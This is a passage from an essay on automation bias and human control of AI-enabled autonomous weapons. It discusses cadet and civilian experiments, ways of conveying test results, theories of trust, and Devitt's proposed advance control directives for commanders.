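In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 officer cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the civilians had an estimated 18 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 8 per cent for the cadets.

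The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate their effects from other differences between the groups. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before chatbots were common. The cadets all attended one selective academy and were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. None of these factors had a significant effect on its own, so the smaller study does not confirm the earlier finding about AI background.

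The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of the rounds analysed. This figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear which rounds were included. The paper describes them as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals, 516 for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are about what one would get by counting every easy round with AI advice. If the paper did count all of those rounds, it counted people as averse to algorithms when they were right, got advice that agreed with them and kept their answer.

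The cadets' response to the description of testing is the result most relevant to what users should be told about a weapon. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was unfinished. The description made almost no difference to the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence that justifies confidence.

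One sentence about testing, which gave no failure rate, nearly doubled how often the cadets changed their minds. The description was unrelated to the quality of the advice in this experiment, although it is sensible to give more weight to a system that has passed its tests. Both versions of the adviser were wrong about half the time, so the cadets who relied more on the "tested" one gained nothing. Whoever writes such a sentence for a real weapon has considerable influence over how soldiers use it.

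The participants were cadets, not experienced operators, and they risked nothing by misidentifying an aircraft on a screen. The experiment also couldn't measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers.

### Ways to pass on test results

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. In its experiments on tasks such as spotting fake reviews, these descriptions could improve joint accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it did well. This is the most direct evidence for giving users a separate failure rate for each condition, though the participants weren't soldiers. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust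 in Machine Learning Models* (2019) examined the effect of stating a single accuracy figure. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust. The first users of a new munition have not seen it perform, so they would have no experience with which to correct an inflated figure from the test report.

A picture of a lorry that the munition mistook for a tank is easier to remember than a percentage. But too few examples can mislead people, as they did the participant who first blamed small red circles. If every picture shows a green lorry in dust, operators may start worrying about green lorries rather than dust. Trainers could vary the colour and model, keep the dust, and include pictures of lorries in clean air that the munition identified correctly. This advice is an inference from Bansal's experiment, in which people learned from their own mistakes and not from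 prepared examples.

A live confidence signal, which shows how certain the classifier is about each target, has the weakest case for use in combat. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure may be accurate in ordinary light, but the sensor could report the same confidence for a cardboard cut-out, or misread every vehicle in fog as a truck. Similarly, KataGo's confidence gave no useful warning until the program had almost lost. People also find probabilities hard to interpret, as Bansal and colleagues point out. And nobody can act on the signal once a munition is beyond recall.

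Operators could practise in a simulator that includes failures. Bansal's participants in effect did this, and most improved if the errors followed a simple pattern. They needed dozens of rounds, however, so a demonstration with two or three failures would probably not be enough. Simulating failures at a realistic rate would not work either. If a munition fails once in 1,000 flights, an operator who practises 100 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it fail. Practising without seeing failures could do harm, since a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

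Trainers therefore have to make failures much more common in training than in real use, and then tell operators the true rate so that they don't become too cautious. It makes sense to also give operators a short table of performance by condition, which shows the frequencies, while practice teaches them to recognise the conditions when tired or in a hurry.

### Is a record of reliability enough?

All of these methods assume that users can rely on a weapon if they know how it has performed. Heather Roff and David Danks challenged this assumption in *Trust but Verify* (2018). They distinguished two forms of trust. We can trust a tool because it has worked predictably, without knowing how it works. We trust a colleague partly because we understand their values, beliefs and dispositions, and so can judge what they would do in a situation new to both of us.

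Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will adapt to a complex and changing battlefield, so its past behaviour will not make it predictable enough for the first form of trust. Soldiers would need something closer to the second. But the usual ways of buying weapons, training soldiers and deploying both give soldiers no opportunity to develop that trust, so Roff and Danks call for changes to those practices.

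Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, attach more value to performance, counting the trust people can have in it as a form of "indirect control", distinct from direct control such as the ability to override the system. On this view, good testing gives a commander some control over a weapon that nobody can recall. If Roff and Danks are right, that control weakens as soon as the weapon encounters something unlike what it was tested on.

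The experiments support part of their argument. Besides knowing Marvin's accuracy, Bansal's participants needed an idea of why it failed that they could apply to the next object, which is a modest version of understanding a system's dispositions. But they did not need to think of Marvin as having values, because the rule "wrong about small circles" was enough. For most existing weapons, a rule of this sort is all there is to understand. An anti-radar munition, for example, attacks signals that match those stored in its memory.

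Encouraging soldiers to think of a weapon as a colleague also carries a risk. According to Kahn and colleagues, one cause of automation bias is that people credit a system with decision-making abilities beyond those its designers intended. A soldier who believes that a munition "wants" to avoid civilians may expect it to spare a bus that it can't distinguish from a lorry. Long experience with a system doesn't guarantee that users will understand it either, since people made little progress with Marvin's inconsistent errors.

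The argument is stronger for systems like the AI fighter pilots, which choose among many possible actions, because no table could list every dogfight. A pilot who had flown with an agent for months might sense that it tends to close in too fast, and could anticipate trouble in an untested situation. That knowledge would still need checking, because the next software update could make it wrong.

### Advance control directives

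Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders work out their expectations beforehand and write them down. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. A commander would use an "advance control directive" to set out what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

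The planning would take place largely in simulation. The commander would work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. They would slow down systems that act faster than people can think, and speed up systems that spend weeks doing very little. The commander would then sign a document covering, among other things:

- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable
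- the terrain, weather and missions for which the commander authorises it
- the commander's goals and the risks the commander will accept
- who is responsible for each function
- what the system must record for review afterwards

The simulated battlespace has to include things going wrong. Devitt describes a tool for the military simulation framework AFSIM. The tool gives sensors false readings and delays or corrupts messages, so that subordinates carry out orders the commander did not intend. It needed more development before anyone could validate it.

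She acknowledges that patients often cannot foresee the decisions they will face, and that there is plenty of evidence that medical directives have not led to the outcomes that matter. But she argues that machines are easier to limit than medical care, and that what a machine has been set to do will not change later. This answers only part of the difficulty, because the enemy, the weather or the civilians on the road may change even if the machine does not.

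Devitt presents no experiment testing whether commanders who prepare such directives predict a weapon's behaviour better, but the studies above give some reasons for optimism. Horowitz and Kahn's participants deferred more in harder rounds, when they had less time or saw less of the aircraft, whereas a commander writing a directive can take as long as necessary. A written limit such as "no launches over dry tracks" also doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with more complicated error patterns if they had a running summary to consult, and a short directive could provide one.

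Devitt expects directives to contain many more options and branching decisions than orders written for people. An operator with a few minutes before launch could not absorb 40 pages of directives, however accurate. The operator needs the few conditions that rule out a launch, with the rest available to lawyers and planners.

A commander could also form false expectations from the simulator's errors. Someone who spent a week watching the tank-hunting munition in a simulator without dust would sign its directive very confidently, unaware of the main danger. Signatures from several experts might add to that misplaced confidence, given how readily the cadets responded to one sentence about testing. Devitt draws an analogy with a patient's informed consent and argues that a commander with only partial information cannot properly take responsibility for what follows. By that standard, the commander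 needs to know how well the simulator matched live flights and which conditions nobody compared.

The commander's expectations could be checked by having the commander predict the results of some live flights before signing the directive. If the commander expects one failure in ten flights along a dusty track and the munition fails on six, both the directive and the simulator's model of dust need to be revised. The exercise would be worth repeating after each software update, since a directive based on the old version's failures may permit launches in conditions where only the new version fails.
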